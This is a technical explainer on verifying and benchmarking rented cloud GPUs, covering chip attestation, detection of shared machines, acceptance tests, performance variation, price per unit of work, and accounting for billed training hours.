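Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to establish a chip's identity, type and rough location with one set of measurements. Their method needs no special access and no key from the manufacturer. They tested it on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, a B200, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000.

The identity and type checks use a map of delays inside the chip. A GPU contains many processing units, 132 on the H200 and 148 on the B200, connected to its memory by an on-chip network. Some units are closer than others to a given part of the memory. The program has one unit at a time read from memory, and each read depends on the one before so that the chip can't overlap them. The reads bypass the nearest cache, which would hide the differences in delay. The resulting table has a row for each unit, a column for each tested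 region of memory, and a delay in clock cycles in each cell.

The raw timings fill a large file, so the program reduces them to a summary of counts, averages, variances and extremes. The certificate then has five parts:

C = H(source) ‖ H(config) ‖ H(S) ‖ H(R) ‖ M

H is a hash function and the bars mean "joined to". The hashes cover the program's source code, its settings, the summary S and the archive of raw timings R. M holds the details of the device and the rule for deciding whether it passes. The program separately hashes the network evidence on location. Anyone can recompute the hashes and apply the rule to the summary without owning a GPU. If someone edits the data afterwards, the hashes stop matching. The hashes can't prove that the numbers came from a real GPU, and Alpay and Alpay accept that the certificate proves only that the evidence is consistent.

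Alpay and Alpay give strong evidence that a GPU's delay map is stable, but weaker evidence that it is distinctive. They kept an RTX 5090 at full load for six hours and took 358 maps. The typical delay varied by 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average, and every map correlated with the first at above 0.9997. They also compared the RTX 5090 with the RTX PRO 6000 and matched every processing unit to the correct card. But these are different products, with 170 and 188 units, and the name reported by the driver would normally distinguish them. Alpay and Alpay leave the harder case of two chips of the same model to earlier research.

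The evidence on hardware type is better. The test program reads memory directly, bypassing the caches, and looks for groups of units that share the same near and far memory regions.

| GPU | Processing units | How they divide | Extra delay to reach the far side |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 80 | No division | None |
| H200 | 132 | Two groups of 66 | 31 cycles |
| B200 | 148 | Two groups of 74 | 30 cycles |

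The B200 is two pieces of silicon joined together, and its extra delay of 15.5 nanoseconds is the time taken to cross between them. A provider that sold a V100 as a B200 would have to imitate this pattern. The three chips come from three generations, though, so the test doesn't show that the method can distinguish an H100 from the closely related H200.

Alpay and Alpay checked the location of the B200's server by timing network messages. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a reply arrives 0.79 milliseconds after the request, the machine is at most 79 kilometres away. They used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measuring devices with published positions, and 169 of the devices got a reply from the server. One recorded an impossibly short time, evidently because its registered position was wrong. Measurements from the rest showed that the server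 was within 44 kilometres of the claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. A cruder version, which measured outwards from another rented machine, could not rule out Reykjavik for a server supposedly in Sofia.

Replies can't travel faster than light, so a fast reply proves that something is nearby. A slow reply proves little because the host can delay its replies. Even when a reply is fast, the nearby machine could be a relay that forwards questions to a machine in another country. Alpay and Alpay argue that the delay map prevents this because a relay can't reproduce the registered chip's map. But the devices timed replies from a network port on the server, not from the GPU, so a relay at the claimed site could still answer them while the GPU worked elsewhere.

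### Signs of a shared machine

A genuine H100 in the right city may still be shared with other customers. For the server's CPU, Linux records steal time, which is how long a virtual processor had work to do but waited while the hypervisor ran something else. The "top" command shows it as a percentage marked "st". It should stay close to zero on a server with only one tenant. A steady 10% means the tenant's programs get about nine-tenths of the CPU time they need, which on a GPU server can leave the GPUs waiting for data.

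The hypervisor supplies the steal time figure, so a dishonest host can report zero. To check it, the tenant can time a fixed calculation against a clock outside the provider's control. If the calculation took 60 seconds on the first day and now takes 66, the processor is slower for some reason, whatever steal time the host reports. Bare-metal servers have no steal time.

Steal time doesn't cover the GPU, which a host can also divide among several customers. The simplest test is to try to fill the GPU's memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, and if the tenant can obtain only 50, something else is using the rest. In principle a host could hide the shortage by moving part of the tenant's data into the server's ordinary memory, which the GPU accesses much more slowly.

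Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built four probes that can detect this kind of competition. Each probe is a task whose normal duration the tester knows, and it takes longer when other work is using the same part of the GPU. Monfared and colleagues designed the probes for an outside inspector who wants to know whether a GPU's owner is secretly running AI models, and who trusts neither the computer nor the chip, but the same principle applies to a tenant. They suggest detecting covert sharing as a future use, but did not test it.

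| Probe | Task | Tested on | Shift when AI models competed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of work | Try inputs until the hash of one falls below a target | T4 | Moderate delay from a 2 GB model, longer from a 9 GB one |
| Delay function | A long chain of squarings, each needing the last result | T4 | Slower, depending on how much each model used the general-purpose cores |
| Matrix multiplication | Multiply matrices of 32,768 rows and columns until a hash meets a target | H100 | Larger models caused larger delays |
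| Memory residency | Hash scattered pieces of a 60 GB block of random data in GPU memory | H100 | Visible delay once a 72-billion-parameter model pushed part of the block out |

The T4 is an older, much smaller data-centre GPU. The memory probe gave the clearest signal. In 550 measurements without a competing model, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in the server's ordinary memory than when it was on the GPU.

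Proof of work is much noisier, because finding a solution is a matter of luck and the times vary widely even on an idle GPU. Monfared and colleagues offer a statistical test for this. The tester adds up the time for n solutions and raises an alarm if the total exceeds

threshold = χ² ÷ 2λ

where λ is the number of solutions per second expected of an undisturbed GPU, and χ² comes from a standard statistical table (the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom). If the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and ignores network delays, 20 solutions have to take 39% longer than expected before the alarm goes off. With 400 solutions, about 8% is enough. The chain of squarings takes nearly the same time on every run, so it needs far fewer repetitions.

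The probes also use power. Monfared and colleagues ran each one for ten minutes beside a working language model. Proof of work, the delay function and matrix multiplication kept the GPU busy throughout, slowed the language model and raised the GPU's power draw by what the researchers call a non-trivial amount. The memory probe ran only at random moments, up to two minutes apart, and added negligible power, but its 60-gigabyte block took up three-quarters of an H100's memory. A large training job is unlikely to leave that much memory free, so a tenant would do better to run the probes before the job starts or on a server it has taken out of use. Some marketplaces accept the extra load as routine. io.net makes its suppliers' machines complete a proof of work every hour, and suppliers should expect some load for up to 15 minutes each time, according to its help page *proof of work*.

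These probes give statistical indications, not proof. Monfared and colleagues set no alarm thresholds for particular GPUs and did not measure how often the probes would raise a false alarm or miss a competing job. A slow result may come from another customer, an overheated chip, a program the tenant forgot to stop, or normal speed differences between genuine chips. The probes can't detect a neighbour that is idle while they run, and may miss a small job that fits into the 20 gigabytes the memory probe doesn't occupy. A tenant who gets a slow result has grounds to ask for another server, but would struggle to get a refund on that evidence. A failed signature check, or a driver that reports the wrong model, is much harder for the provider to explain away.

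## Benchmarking what the hardware delivers

A genuine H100 with no other customer on it can still run slowly. It may sit in a hot part of the data centre, have worn memory, or reach the rest of the cluster through a damaged cable. A tenant finds such machines by running an acceptance test, a fixed set of checks and benchmarks, before starting real work. The tenant can also use the results to compare speeds between providers, or to see whether the same server has slowed down a month later.

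### The test in order

*SuperBench* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system Microsoft uses to check the GPU servers in its Azure cloud. The system tests individual parts before whole workloads and single servers before groups, and it removes faulty servers after each phase so that they can't spoil later results. Microsoft has released the benchmarks as open source, so a tenant can run them in the same order.

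The test begins with matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the GPU calculates. Multiplying two matrices of n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ operations, or about 70 trillion for n = 32,768. A GPU that finishes in 0.104 seconds runs at 678 trillion FLOP/s. *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) reports that speed for an H100 tested by Modal, a company that rents GPUs from the big cloud providers and resells them. That is 69% of the 989 trillion that Nvidia lists, and a gap of that size is normal. *ShuntServe* (2026), a study of running AI models on cheap rented GPUs, measured about 55 trillion FLOP/s on a smaller Nvidia chip, the L4, against a listed 121 trillion. The tenant should therefore compare its result with speeds measured on other GPUs of the same type, since no GPU will match the specification sheet.

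A low score can mean that the GPU has slowed its clock because of heat or a power limit, or that the provider has supplied a slower version of the chip. Modal's score of 678 trillion came from the SXM version of the H100, which sits on a board shared with other GPUs. The H100 NVL, which plugs into an ordinary PCIe expansion slot, scored 405 trillion.

The next benchmark measures memory bandwidth. The GPU reads three long lists of numbers, does a little arithmetic and writes a fourth list, so the speed depends almost entirely on the memory. A low result can point to worn memory chips. The A100, the generation before the H100, has spare rows of memory cells that automatically replace failing ones. Xiong and colleagues found that 5.6% of Azure servers where spare rows had covered one to ten errors ran real workloads more slowly, compared with 83.3% of those with more than ten. The tenant should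 record the number of replaced rows along with the bandwidth.

After testing the GPUs, the tenant tests the links between them. In training, thousands of GPUs combine their results, usually with an operation called an all-reduce, in which each GPU contributes a list of numbers and every GPU receives the totals. Running an all-reduce inside one server tests the direct links between its eight GPUs, while running it across servers tests the network cards, cables and switches. *Validation*, a help page from the GPU cloud company Verda, gives a pass mark that tenants can use. On one of Verda's cluster types, an all-reduce across all the servers has to reach 350 gigabytes a second before the company hands over the cluster.

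Some network faults appear only under load. Large clusters have spare links, and in a 24-server test, Xiong and colleagues found that losing more than half of the spares on some switches slowed several pairs of servers, but only when the pairs communicated at the same time. The 256 servers in the example cluster form 32,640 pairs, which Microsoft tests in 255 rounds of 128 simultaneous pairs. This takes just over two hours at an assumed 30 seconds a round. A shorter version needs only one round for each level of switches in the network, or about a minute and a half for three levels, but it tests far fewer pairs.

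Matrix multiplication and an all-reduce are also worth running together. Some of Azure's A100 servers passed both tests separately and slowed down only when calculation and communication overlapped, because the two competed for a cache inside the GPU.

A storage test measures how quickly the servers can read training data and save copies of the model. Many providers use fio, which can bypass the operating system's cache. Without that setting, a server may appear to have a fast disk when it is reading from memory. Verda repeats its storage test every week and flags any result more than 15% from the baseline.

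Heat takes time to build up, so the tenant then keeps the GPUs at full load while recording their temperature, clock speed and error counts. *ClusterBench* (Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues, 2026), a system for testing whole clusters, ran each benchmark for at least ten minutes. The most thorough level of NVIDIA's diagnostic program takes 45 to 90 minutes, according to AWS's *Deep health checks*. Belotti and Chang report that one large provider ran its H100s too hot for a few months in 2025, sometimes above 90°C. The chips begin to lose speed in the mid-70s, and at 94°C they delivered about half their peak. Climate affects the network too. Microsoft found 35 times as many faulty network links in its tropical data centres as in those at higher latitudes.

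The last test is a short run of the tenant's real training job on the whole cluster. Timing starts after the first few steps, which are often slow. The test catches outdated software, wrong settings, and faults that appear only in particular programs. Xiong and colleagues ran six common workloads on servers that had slowed down, and 21.5% of those servers were slow on only one of the six. Crusoe also runs multi-server training jobs before it hands over a cluster.

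Testing costs money if the provider has started billing. The example cluster costs $5,120 an hour, so a three-hour acceptance test costs $15,360, or 0.4% of the month's bill. The same test would take up most of a five-hour rental, which is why Belotti and Chang argue against deep tests on newly started machines. Modal holds many of its machines for less than a day, and its providers already test them, so it runs quick checks at the start and deep ones weekly on any machine it keeps. Belotti and Chang say that faulty GPUs almost never reach Modal's customers.

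Whether a tenant can rely on the provider's tests depends on what those tests cover. Microsoft's system flagged as defective 10.36% of the servers it checked, and a provider without such a system would presumably pass many slow servers on to customers. Verda runs most of its speed tests after the cluster goes live, when a poor result no longer delays the handover. A tenant can ask for the provider's results or run the tests itself with tools such as the health scanner in Google Cloud's *Test clusters*.

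### How much identical GPUs differ

Several studies have measured how much GPUs of the same model differ. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022) compared them at five computing centres. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 GPUs in Meta's data centres. Ujeniya and colleagues tested university clusters in Erlangen, Germany, for over a year. *The Case of the Elusive Application Performance on Production GPU Supercomputers* (Wei, Pradeep and Bhatele, 2026) repeatedly ran whole programs on 64 servers of two American supercomputers, Perlmutter and Frontier. Two other studies tracked cloud servers without GPUs over time. *TUNA* (Freischuetz, Kroth and Kanellis, 2025) covered Microsoft Azure, and *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?* (Henning, Vogel and colleagues, 2025) covered AWS.

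| Study | What it measured | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* | Matrix multiplication on two large GPU clusters | 18% of GPUs on one and 9% on the other were 6–7% slower than the fastest |
| Golden and colleagues | Matrix multiplication on Meta's GPUs | 1.64–14.04% between GPUs; 0.98–6.46% between runs on one GPU |
| Ujeniya and colleagues | Matrix multiplication and memory bandwidth on university GPUs | Up to 5% in computing speed; under 0.05% in memory bandwidth |
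| Wei and colleagues | AI training programs on 64 servers over four months | Slowest runs took up to 1.4 times (Perlmutter) and 2.6 times (Frontier) as long as the fastest, leaving out outliers |
| Freischuetz and colleagues | 43,641 Azure virtual machines over 68 weeks | Under 1% for processors and disks, 4.92% for memory, 8.82% for processor caches |
| Henning and colleagues | A data-processing program on AWS over three months | Under 3.7% |

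The percentages measure different things. Wei and colleagues compare the slowest runs with the fastest, so a few bad runs can produce a large figure. Ujeniya and colleagues give the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which leaves out the slowest and fastest 5%. The two studies of ordinary servers use the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average), which gives a smaller figure still.

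Differences between chips probably explain part of the variation in computing speed. Because of how they are manufactured, some chips need more power than others to run at the same clock speed, and a GPU slows its clock when it reaches its power or temperature limit. On Meta's A100s, clock speeds differed by as much as 500 MHz. The differences are largest during matrix multiplication because it pushes a GPU to these limits.

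Memory bandwidth should hardly differ between healthy GPUs of the same model. Ujeniya and colleagues found almost no variation on the A40, A100, H100 or H200, because reading memory did not push the GPUs to their power limit. A 38% gap is more likely to come from faulty units or from how providers set up their servers. SiliconANGLE's *Seeking the Holy Grail* (2026) similarly argued, based on another study that used Silicon Data's benchmark, that the system around the GPU now makes more difference than the GPU. A tenant can ask for another server if the server is at fault, but can do less about ordinary differences between chips, except allow for them in the price.

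The speed of whole programs varies much more than that of single GPUs, probably in large part because of the network. Wei and colleagues note that AI training sends very large messages, so it slows down when other jobs crowd the same links. Maintenance also matters, as on Frontier, where one scientific program's running time became much steadier after routine work in January 2025. An acceptance test on a quiet day can't predict the speed on a busy one, so the tenant should repeat the all-reduce test during the rental.

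Time of day makes little difference to performance in the ordinary cloud, where Henning and colleagues found daily and weekly variation of at most 2.5%. Freischuetz and colleagues found one large exception, "burstable" machines, which earn credits for short bursts of speed. In a database test, these machines lost more than half of their speed once the credits ran out. Neither study included GPUs, so they don't show how steady a GPU cluster's performance is over a month.

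### How one slow GPU holds up the rest

Most large training runs are synchronous. At each step, every GPU works on its share of the data, and then all of them combine their results before any can begin the next step. The time for a step is therefore the longest time that any GPU takes:

step time = max(t₁, t₂, …, t₂₀₄₈)

Suppose one of the 2,048 GPUs in the example cluster runs at 90% speed and the rest run at full speed. If steps consist entirely of calculation, each step takes 11% longer and the cluster delivers 90% of the work it could have done. The slow GPU costs $1,800 for the month, but the lost work is worth $368,640 at the rental price.

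The risk of getting a slow GPU grows with the size of the job. If 1% of a provider's GPUs are slow, a tenant that rents a single eight-GPU server has an 8% chance of getting at least one of them, while a tenant that rents 2,048 GPUs will get about 20. Where slow GPUs are common, even small jobs can get them. On the cluster where *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* found 18% of the GPUs to be slower, a user who asked for four GPUs received a slower one 40–50% of the time.

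Real training steps include more than calculation, and some GPUs spend part of each step waiting. In pipeline parallelism, for example, groups of GPUs each handle a few layers of the model and pass the results on, so a delay in one group may overlap with waiting in another. Golden and colleagues modelled a job with one GPU slowed to 1,200 MHz. The 95th-percentile step time, which only one step in 20 exceeds, rose by between 6.87% and 18.34%, depending on which group contained the slow GPU. They then deliberately slowed real GPUs and found that the best position was the one the model had predicted. A tenant whose provider won't replace a slow GPU can therefore reduce the delay by assigning that GPU to a different group.

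A bad cable can slow a job just as a bad chip can. Yeruva (2026) warns in *Closing the GPU Cluster Validation Gap*, an article about AMD's testing software, that one weak link between GPUs or one slow network connection can make a server slow enough to hold up the entire job. A tenant with a large synchronous job should therefore test every server and look first at the slowest, since a good average can hide it.

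### Telling a slow GPU from a noisy result

A single benchmark run is unreliable because the same GPU gives slightly different results each time. The tenant should run each test several times and take the median. If ten runs reach 680 trillion FLOP/s and an eleventh reaches only 340 trillion because of a background task, the average falls to 649 trillion but the median stays at 680 trillion.

The median has the opposite weakness, because it hides a GPU that really does stall in one run out of 11. Xiong and colleagues solve this by comparing all the measurements at once. For each server, they calculate F(x), the share of measurements at or below each value x, and then measure the distance between two servers as:

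d = ∫ |F₁(x) − F₂(x)| ÷ max(F₁(x), F₂(x)) dx

They scale the result to lie between 0 and 1. Two servers with identical results have a distance of 0 and a similarity of 1.

Microsoft uses this measure to determine normal performance. The program picks the server whose results are most similar to those of the other servers and makes it the reference. It removes every server whose similarity to the reference is at or below a chosen threshold, picks a new reference from the rest, and repeats until no more servers are removed. Later tests compare each server with the final reference and count only worse performance as a difference, so an unusually fast server doesn't fail.

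A tenant that builds a reference from its own cluster in this way won't notice if every server is slow. If the cooling is poor throughout the building, all 256 servers will look alike and pass. So the tenant also needs a figure from elsewhere, such as its own results at another provider or a published measurement for the same type of GPU and the same software version.

Testing thousands of GPUs produces false alarms. If all 2,048 GPUs are healthy, a test that wrongly fails 1% of healthy GPUs will fail about 20 of them. With seven such tests, about 139 will fail at least one, assuming the tests' errors are independent. The tenant could set a stricter limit, so that each test has only a 5% chance of producing any false alarms, but a GPU would then have to score about four standard deviations below the average to fail. If healthy GPUs' speeds have a standard deviation of 2%, the test would miss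 any GPU less than about 8% slower than average.

It is better to use a looser limit and run the test again on whatever fails. A second run removes failures caused by temporary noise, such as a background task, but not those caused by a chip that is always a little slower than its neighbours. According to *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), such differences are consistent over time, so most of the search for slower GPUs only has to be done once. The contract should settle whether a GPU that is consistently 3% slow counts as defective, so the tenant should agree on a limit, and on the program that measures it, before the rental starts.

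Testing only a sample of servers can be enough when a tenant is choosing between providers. The number needed depends on how much the servers vary:

n = (1.96 × spread ÷ margin)²

To estimate a provider's average speed to within 2% with 95% confidence, a tenant needs to test about 24 servers if the spread (coefficient of variation) is 5%. At the 14.39% spread that the Azure study measured for creating threads, an operating-system task, the tenant would need about 199. Repeating the test on one server doesn't help, because it only measures that server more precisely. Freischuetz and colleagues found that long-running virtual machines seldom move to different hardware, so they started more than 43,000 short-lived ones.

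Sampling is a poor way to accept a large cluster. If three of the 256 servers in the example were faulty, the tenant would have to test 162 servers for a 95% chance of finding a faulty one, and could still miss the other two.

### The price of a reference hour

Once the tenant knows how fast a GPU runs, it can turn the hourly price into a price for a fixed amount of work. A reference hour is the work that a GPU does in one hour at the reference speed:

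price per reference hour = hourly price ÷ relative speed

A GPU that costs $2.50 an hour and delivers 90% of the reference speed costs $2.50 ÷ 0.90, or $2.78, per reference hour. If the whole example cluster ran at 90%, the 1,474,560 GPU-hours on the invoice would amount to 1,327,104 reference hours. A synchronous job runs at roughly the speed of its slowest GPU, so a single GPU at 90% can raise the price of every reference hour to nearly $2.78.

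This calculation can change the ranking of two similar offers, since a GPU that costs $2.70 an hour and runs at full speed is cheaper per reference hour than one that costs $2.50 and runs at 90%. It rarely closes the price gap between types of provider. *AquiLLM* (2026), a study of an AI system for scientific research, reports that in September 2026 specialist clouds listed H100s at about $2–3.50 an hour, and AWS and Azure at about $7–11. A $2.50 GPU would cost as much per reference hour as a $7 one only if it ran at 36% of the speed.

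The answer also depends on what the job does. By Modal's figures for matrix multiplication, the H100 NVL runs at 60% of the speed of the SXM version, so at $2.50 an hour it costs $4.19 per SXM-equivalent hour. But the NVL was almost three times as fast as the SXM at one kind of copying from the server's ordinary memory to the GPU, so a job that spends most of its time loading data might run faster on the NVL.

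A tenant that knows how much of its job's time goes to each kind of work can combine the benchmark results into one price. It divides each share of the time by the relative speed for that kind of work, adds the quotients, and multiplies the sum by the hourly price. If a job spends 60% of its time on calculation, which runs at 90% speed, and the other 40% on work that runs at full speed, the price is $2.50 × (0.60 ÷ 0.90 + 0.40), or $2.67 per reference hour.

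Jobs vary widely in which parts of a GPU they use. *Agora* (2025), a proposal to charge customers for the parts they use, compared 321 workloads on the same server of eight B200s. With the extremes excluded, use of the matrix-multiplication hardware still differed by a factor of 24.6 and use of memory bandwidth by a factor of 45.5. Under the proposed pricing formula, customers would have paid between 0.26 and 1.50 times the flat hourly charge.

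Providers differ in more than speed. Modal adjusts its internal prices for faults it has found in particular machine types and regions. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), a rating by the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 77 GPU clouds and reviews them on criteria such as networking, storage, monitoring, support and security. CoreWeave and Nebius are in the top tier, Google Cloud and Oracle are in the next, and only 19 of the smaller, GPU-focused clouds earned a medal. The ratings can help a tenant shortlist providers, but the tenant still has to test its own servers, because a highly rated provider can supply a slow one.

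### Misleading and rigged benchmarks

Synthetic benchmarks, which run artificial tasks instead of real programs, can understate or overstate how well a GPU will run a tenant's program. Matrix multiplication runs into a GPU's power limit, so it can make the GPU look slower than it would be in a job that uses less power. A GPU can also pass every synthetic test and then run the tenant's program badly, as happened with some of Azure's servers. Belotti and Chang found that one provider's H100s were 50% slower than two others' at generating images, a difference that the specification sheet would not have shown.

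Ujeniya and colleagues defend synthetic tests by arguing that a real program uses many parts of the machine at once, so a slow result doesn't show which part is at fault. Tenants should use their own job to judge whether the cluster is good enough, and synthetic tests to identify the part that needs replacing.

Providers also have reasons to do well on a benchmark that customers recognize. A dishonest provider could detect a popular test program by name and raise the GPUs' power limit while it runs, or reserve its coolest servers for reviewers. None of these studies reports a provider doing so, but the opportunity exists because benchmark code is often public, and SemiAnalysis publishes its ClusterMAX criteria and encourages providers to build their services around them. Building to published criteria doesn't harm customers when the criteria describe useful features, such as good monitoring,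 but a speed test is easier to game.

The tenant's real training job is the hardest benchmark to rig, because the provider could only improve the result by speeding up the work the tenant is paying for. Synthetic tests are harder to rig if the tenant runs them unannounced, on every server, with its own compiled copy of the program and varied matrix sizes. The tenant can also compare clock speeds and temperatures during the benchmark with those during training. If the GPUs run at 1,900 MHz in a ten-minute test but 1,500 MHz in an equally demanding stretch of the real job, the tenant should ask the provider what changed.

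## Recording what a training job does with the hours it is billed for

An acceptance test measures how fast the GPUs can run, but the tenant also pays for hours when the GPUs do nothing useful because the training program is restarting, saving its progress or waiting for a failed server. To find out how the billed hours were used, the tenant keeps readings from the GPUs and a log that the training program writes as it runs. The tenant can then join the two records to sort every billed GPU-hour into one of four classes.

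### What the GPU's readings mean

The "GPU utilization" percentage in nvidia-smi is the easiest reading to get. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the share of the last sample period in which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. The sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. A program that keeps only one of an H100's 132 processing units busy therefore reads as 100%. The figure can also stay high while a GPU only waits for others, according to the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference*. PyTorch's *torch.cuda.utilization* returns the same number.

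NVIDIA's monitoring toolkit, DCGM (Data Center GPU Manager), reads more informative counters inside the chip. NVIDIA's *Profiling* gives the definitions:

- SM activity is the share of time the processing units had work, averaged over all of them. If 66 of the 132 units are busy throughout, it reads 50%. NVIDIA treats 80% as necessary for effective use but not sufficient, because a unit that is waiting for memory still counts as active.
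- Tensor activity is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix-multiplication circuits were working. A reading of 20% can mean that a fifth of the units worked all the time, or that all of them worked a fifth of the time.
- Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
- Link traffic is the number of bytes per second that the GPU exchanges with its neighbours over NVLink, and with the rest of the server over PCIe.

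Tensor activity comes closest to measuring the work of training, but it doesn't reflect clock speed. A GPU that has slowed from 1,900 to 1,500 MHz can show the same tensor activity while doing 21% less work, so the tenant should record the clock speed too.

Power draw is a useful cross-check. An H100 on an SXM board can draw up to 700 watts, and draws much less while it waits. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes power swings of tens of megawatts, enough to strain electricity grids, when all the GPUs in a training run paused together. If utilization reads 100% while tensor activity and link traffic are at zero and power is low, the job has probably hung.

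DCGM reports averages once a second by default, and at most ten times a second, with little effect on the job. The averages do not show which program caused them. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to read similar counters from inside a program, by sampling them before and after a piece of work. A training script could use this to measure each of its steps.

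The readings take up little storage. The cluster-software company Lablup helps run a cluster of 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers. According to its *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), about 750 kinds of reading, taken every 30 seconds for 55 days, came to 126 gigabytes. At that rate, the 256 servers in the example run would produce about 280 gigabytes in 30 days.

### Who controls the readings

All of these figures pass through the GPU's firmware and driver, so a host that can fake the GPU's name can fake them too. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor also hides the server's fans, power supplies and total power draw. Reading DCGM's counters requires administrator rights, so a tenant who rents only a container usually has to rely on the provider's dashboard.

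Providers vary in what they show tenants. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), an earlier edition of SemiAnalysis's rating, lists the readings SemiAnalysis looks for, including SM and tensor activity, memory errors, temperatures, power draw, link traffic and the operating system's own error messages. A tenant can use the list when negotiating a contract.

A provider can also divide one GPU into as many as seven partitions and rent them separately. In NVIDIA's example, two partitions each held 42 of a chip's 98 available processing units and were about 98.6% active. Activity across the whole GPU was 84.5%, because one-seventh of the units belonged to neither partition. A tenant who sees only its own partition would measure 98.6% and learn nothing about the rest of the chip.

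The tenant can test the counters by giving the GPU a known load. NVIDIA supplies a program for this, which produced about 253 trillion operations a second and a tensor activity of about 93% on an A100. The matrix multiplication from the acceptance test can also serve as the load. The counter is wrong if it reads 40% when the GPU finishes the work on time.

A provider that charges by the hour gains little from faking activity readings. Faking is a greater risk when an outside checker relies on the readings, because the tenant may then have a motive too.

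### The training log as a second meter

In each training step, the program processes a batch of text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjusts the model. It periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and everything else it needs to resume after a crash. The program already has the times of these events, so the tenant only has to make it log them.

For each step, the log should record the run's name, the step number, the start time and duration, the number of tokens, and the servers used. It should also record when each checkpoint starts and ends, and each restart with the checkpoint it resumed from. Google Cloud's *Monitor goodput with the ML Goodput Measurement library* describes a ready-made version for Google's AI chips. The developer marks where the program sets up hardware, loads data, runs a step or evaluates the model. The library calculates goodput, the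 share of time spent on progress that was not lost, and breaks down the remaining time by cause.

A tenant can also use an existing log. NVIDIA's *GoodputMeasurement* tool reads a job's output every minute, finds the step numbers and tracks the current step and the highest step reached. After a crash, the current step falls below the highest one, and the difference is the work the job has to repeat.

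The log and the counters are good checks on each other because different software produces them and they measure different things. The counters show whether a GPU was multiplying matrices or waiting, which the log does not record, but the log is needed to tell whether the run kept the results.

Two simple time records can agree closely. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) reports a total of 624.458 GPU-hours of pure training time for 36 runs, and a separate record of how long the training programs were open totals 626.955 hours, a difference of 0.4%. The gap would be wider on a large cluster, where programs spend much longer starting and restarting.

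### Four classes of billed hours

The tenant starts from the invoice, so that the ledger has to account for every hour on it. The example run has 256 servers and 43,200 minutes, or 11,059,200 server-minutes, each worth 0.133 GPU-hours. The program that builds the ledger asks these questions about each server-minute and stops at the first "yes":

1. Was the server unavailable, according to the heartbeats, the provider's history or a failed diagnostic test? If so, the minute is unavailable.
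2. Was the server between steps, for example while the job restarted or saved a checkpoint? If so, the minute is idle.
3. Was it working on a step that the log shows again after a later restart? If so, the minute was redone.
4. If none of these applies, the minute is productive.

Where a minute contains more than one activity, the program can divide it using the times in the log.

Suppose the job saves a checkpoint at step 100,000 and crashes after step 100,370. It restarts from the checkpoint, so steps 100,001 to 100,370 appear twice in the log, and the first set belongs in the redone class. If each step took 4.92 seconds on 248 servers, the repeated work used about 1,000 GPU-hours, which cost about $2,500. The counters would show nothing unusual, because the GPUs were just as busy the first time.

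For the whole example run, the ledger comes out as follows:

| Class | Share | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavailable | 3% | 44,237 | $110,592 |
| Idle during restarts and checkpoints | 3% | 44,237 | $110,592 |
| Spent on work later redone | 2% | 29,491 | $73,728 |
| Productive | 92% | 1,356,595 | $3,391,488 |
| Total | 100% | 1,474,560 | $3,686,400 |

Whether the tenant owes money for the unavailable hours depends on its contract. It pays for the other three classes in any case.

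The tenant can check the productive hours against the amount of training done:

productive GPU-hours = sum over kept steps of (duration in seconds × GPUs taking part) ÷ 3,600

Assuming 10 million tokens a step, training on 5 trillion tokens takes 500,000 steps. If these average 4.92 seconds on 1,987 GPUs (the 97% that were available), the formula gives about 1.36 million GPU-hours, in line with the ledger. The last checkpoint should also be numbered step 500,000. If it isn't, either the log is missing some steps or the job trained on a different amount of text than the tenant believes.

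The example assumes that the job can continue on fewer servers while some are away, which many jobs can't do. If a job needs all 256 servers and one fails for an hour, the ledger shows 8 unavailable GPU-hours and 2,040 idle ones. Spare servers prevent this but also cost money. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports training a 65-billion-parameter model on 60 servers with four more in reserve, and replacing failed servers almost every week. Keeping eight healthy spares all month would add 46,080 idle GPU-hours, worth $115,200, to the example tenant's ledger.

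### How often large runs stop

Developers have published enough figures to judge whether 92% is realistic. The usual reference point is Meta's 2024 Llama 3 run, which used up to 16,384 H100s. It had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned, and still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

More recent results vary widely. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes two larger scales at Meta. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the training of a 501-billion-parameter open model. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) summarizes results from ByteRobust, ByteDance's fault-handling system. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) covers six content recommendation models.

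| Source | Job | Interruptions or failures | Productive time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Up to 16,384 GPUs, 54 days | 466 interruptions | Over 90% |
| *The Ghost in the Datacenter* | 9,600 GPUs, three months | 44,184 detected failures | 97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day | 95–97% |
| Salpekar and colleagues | About 100,000 GPUs | One failure every 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new recovery method |
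| Reflection AI | 6,144 GPUs, 21.9 days | 103 recoveries | 77.0% |
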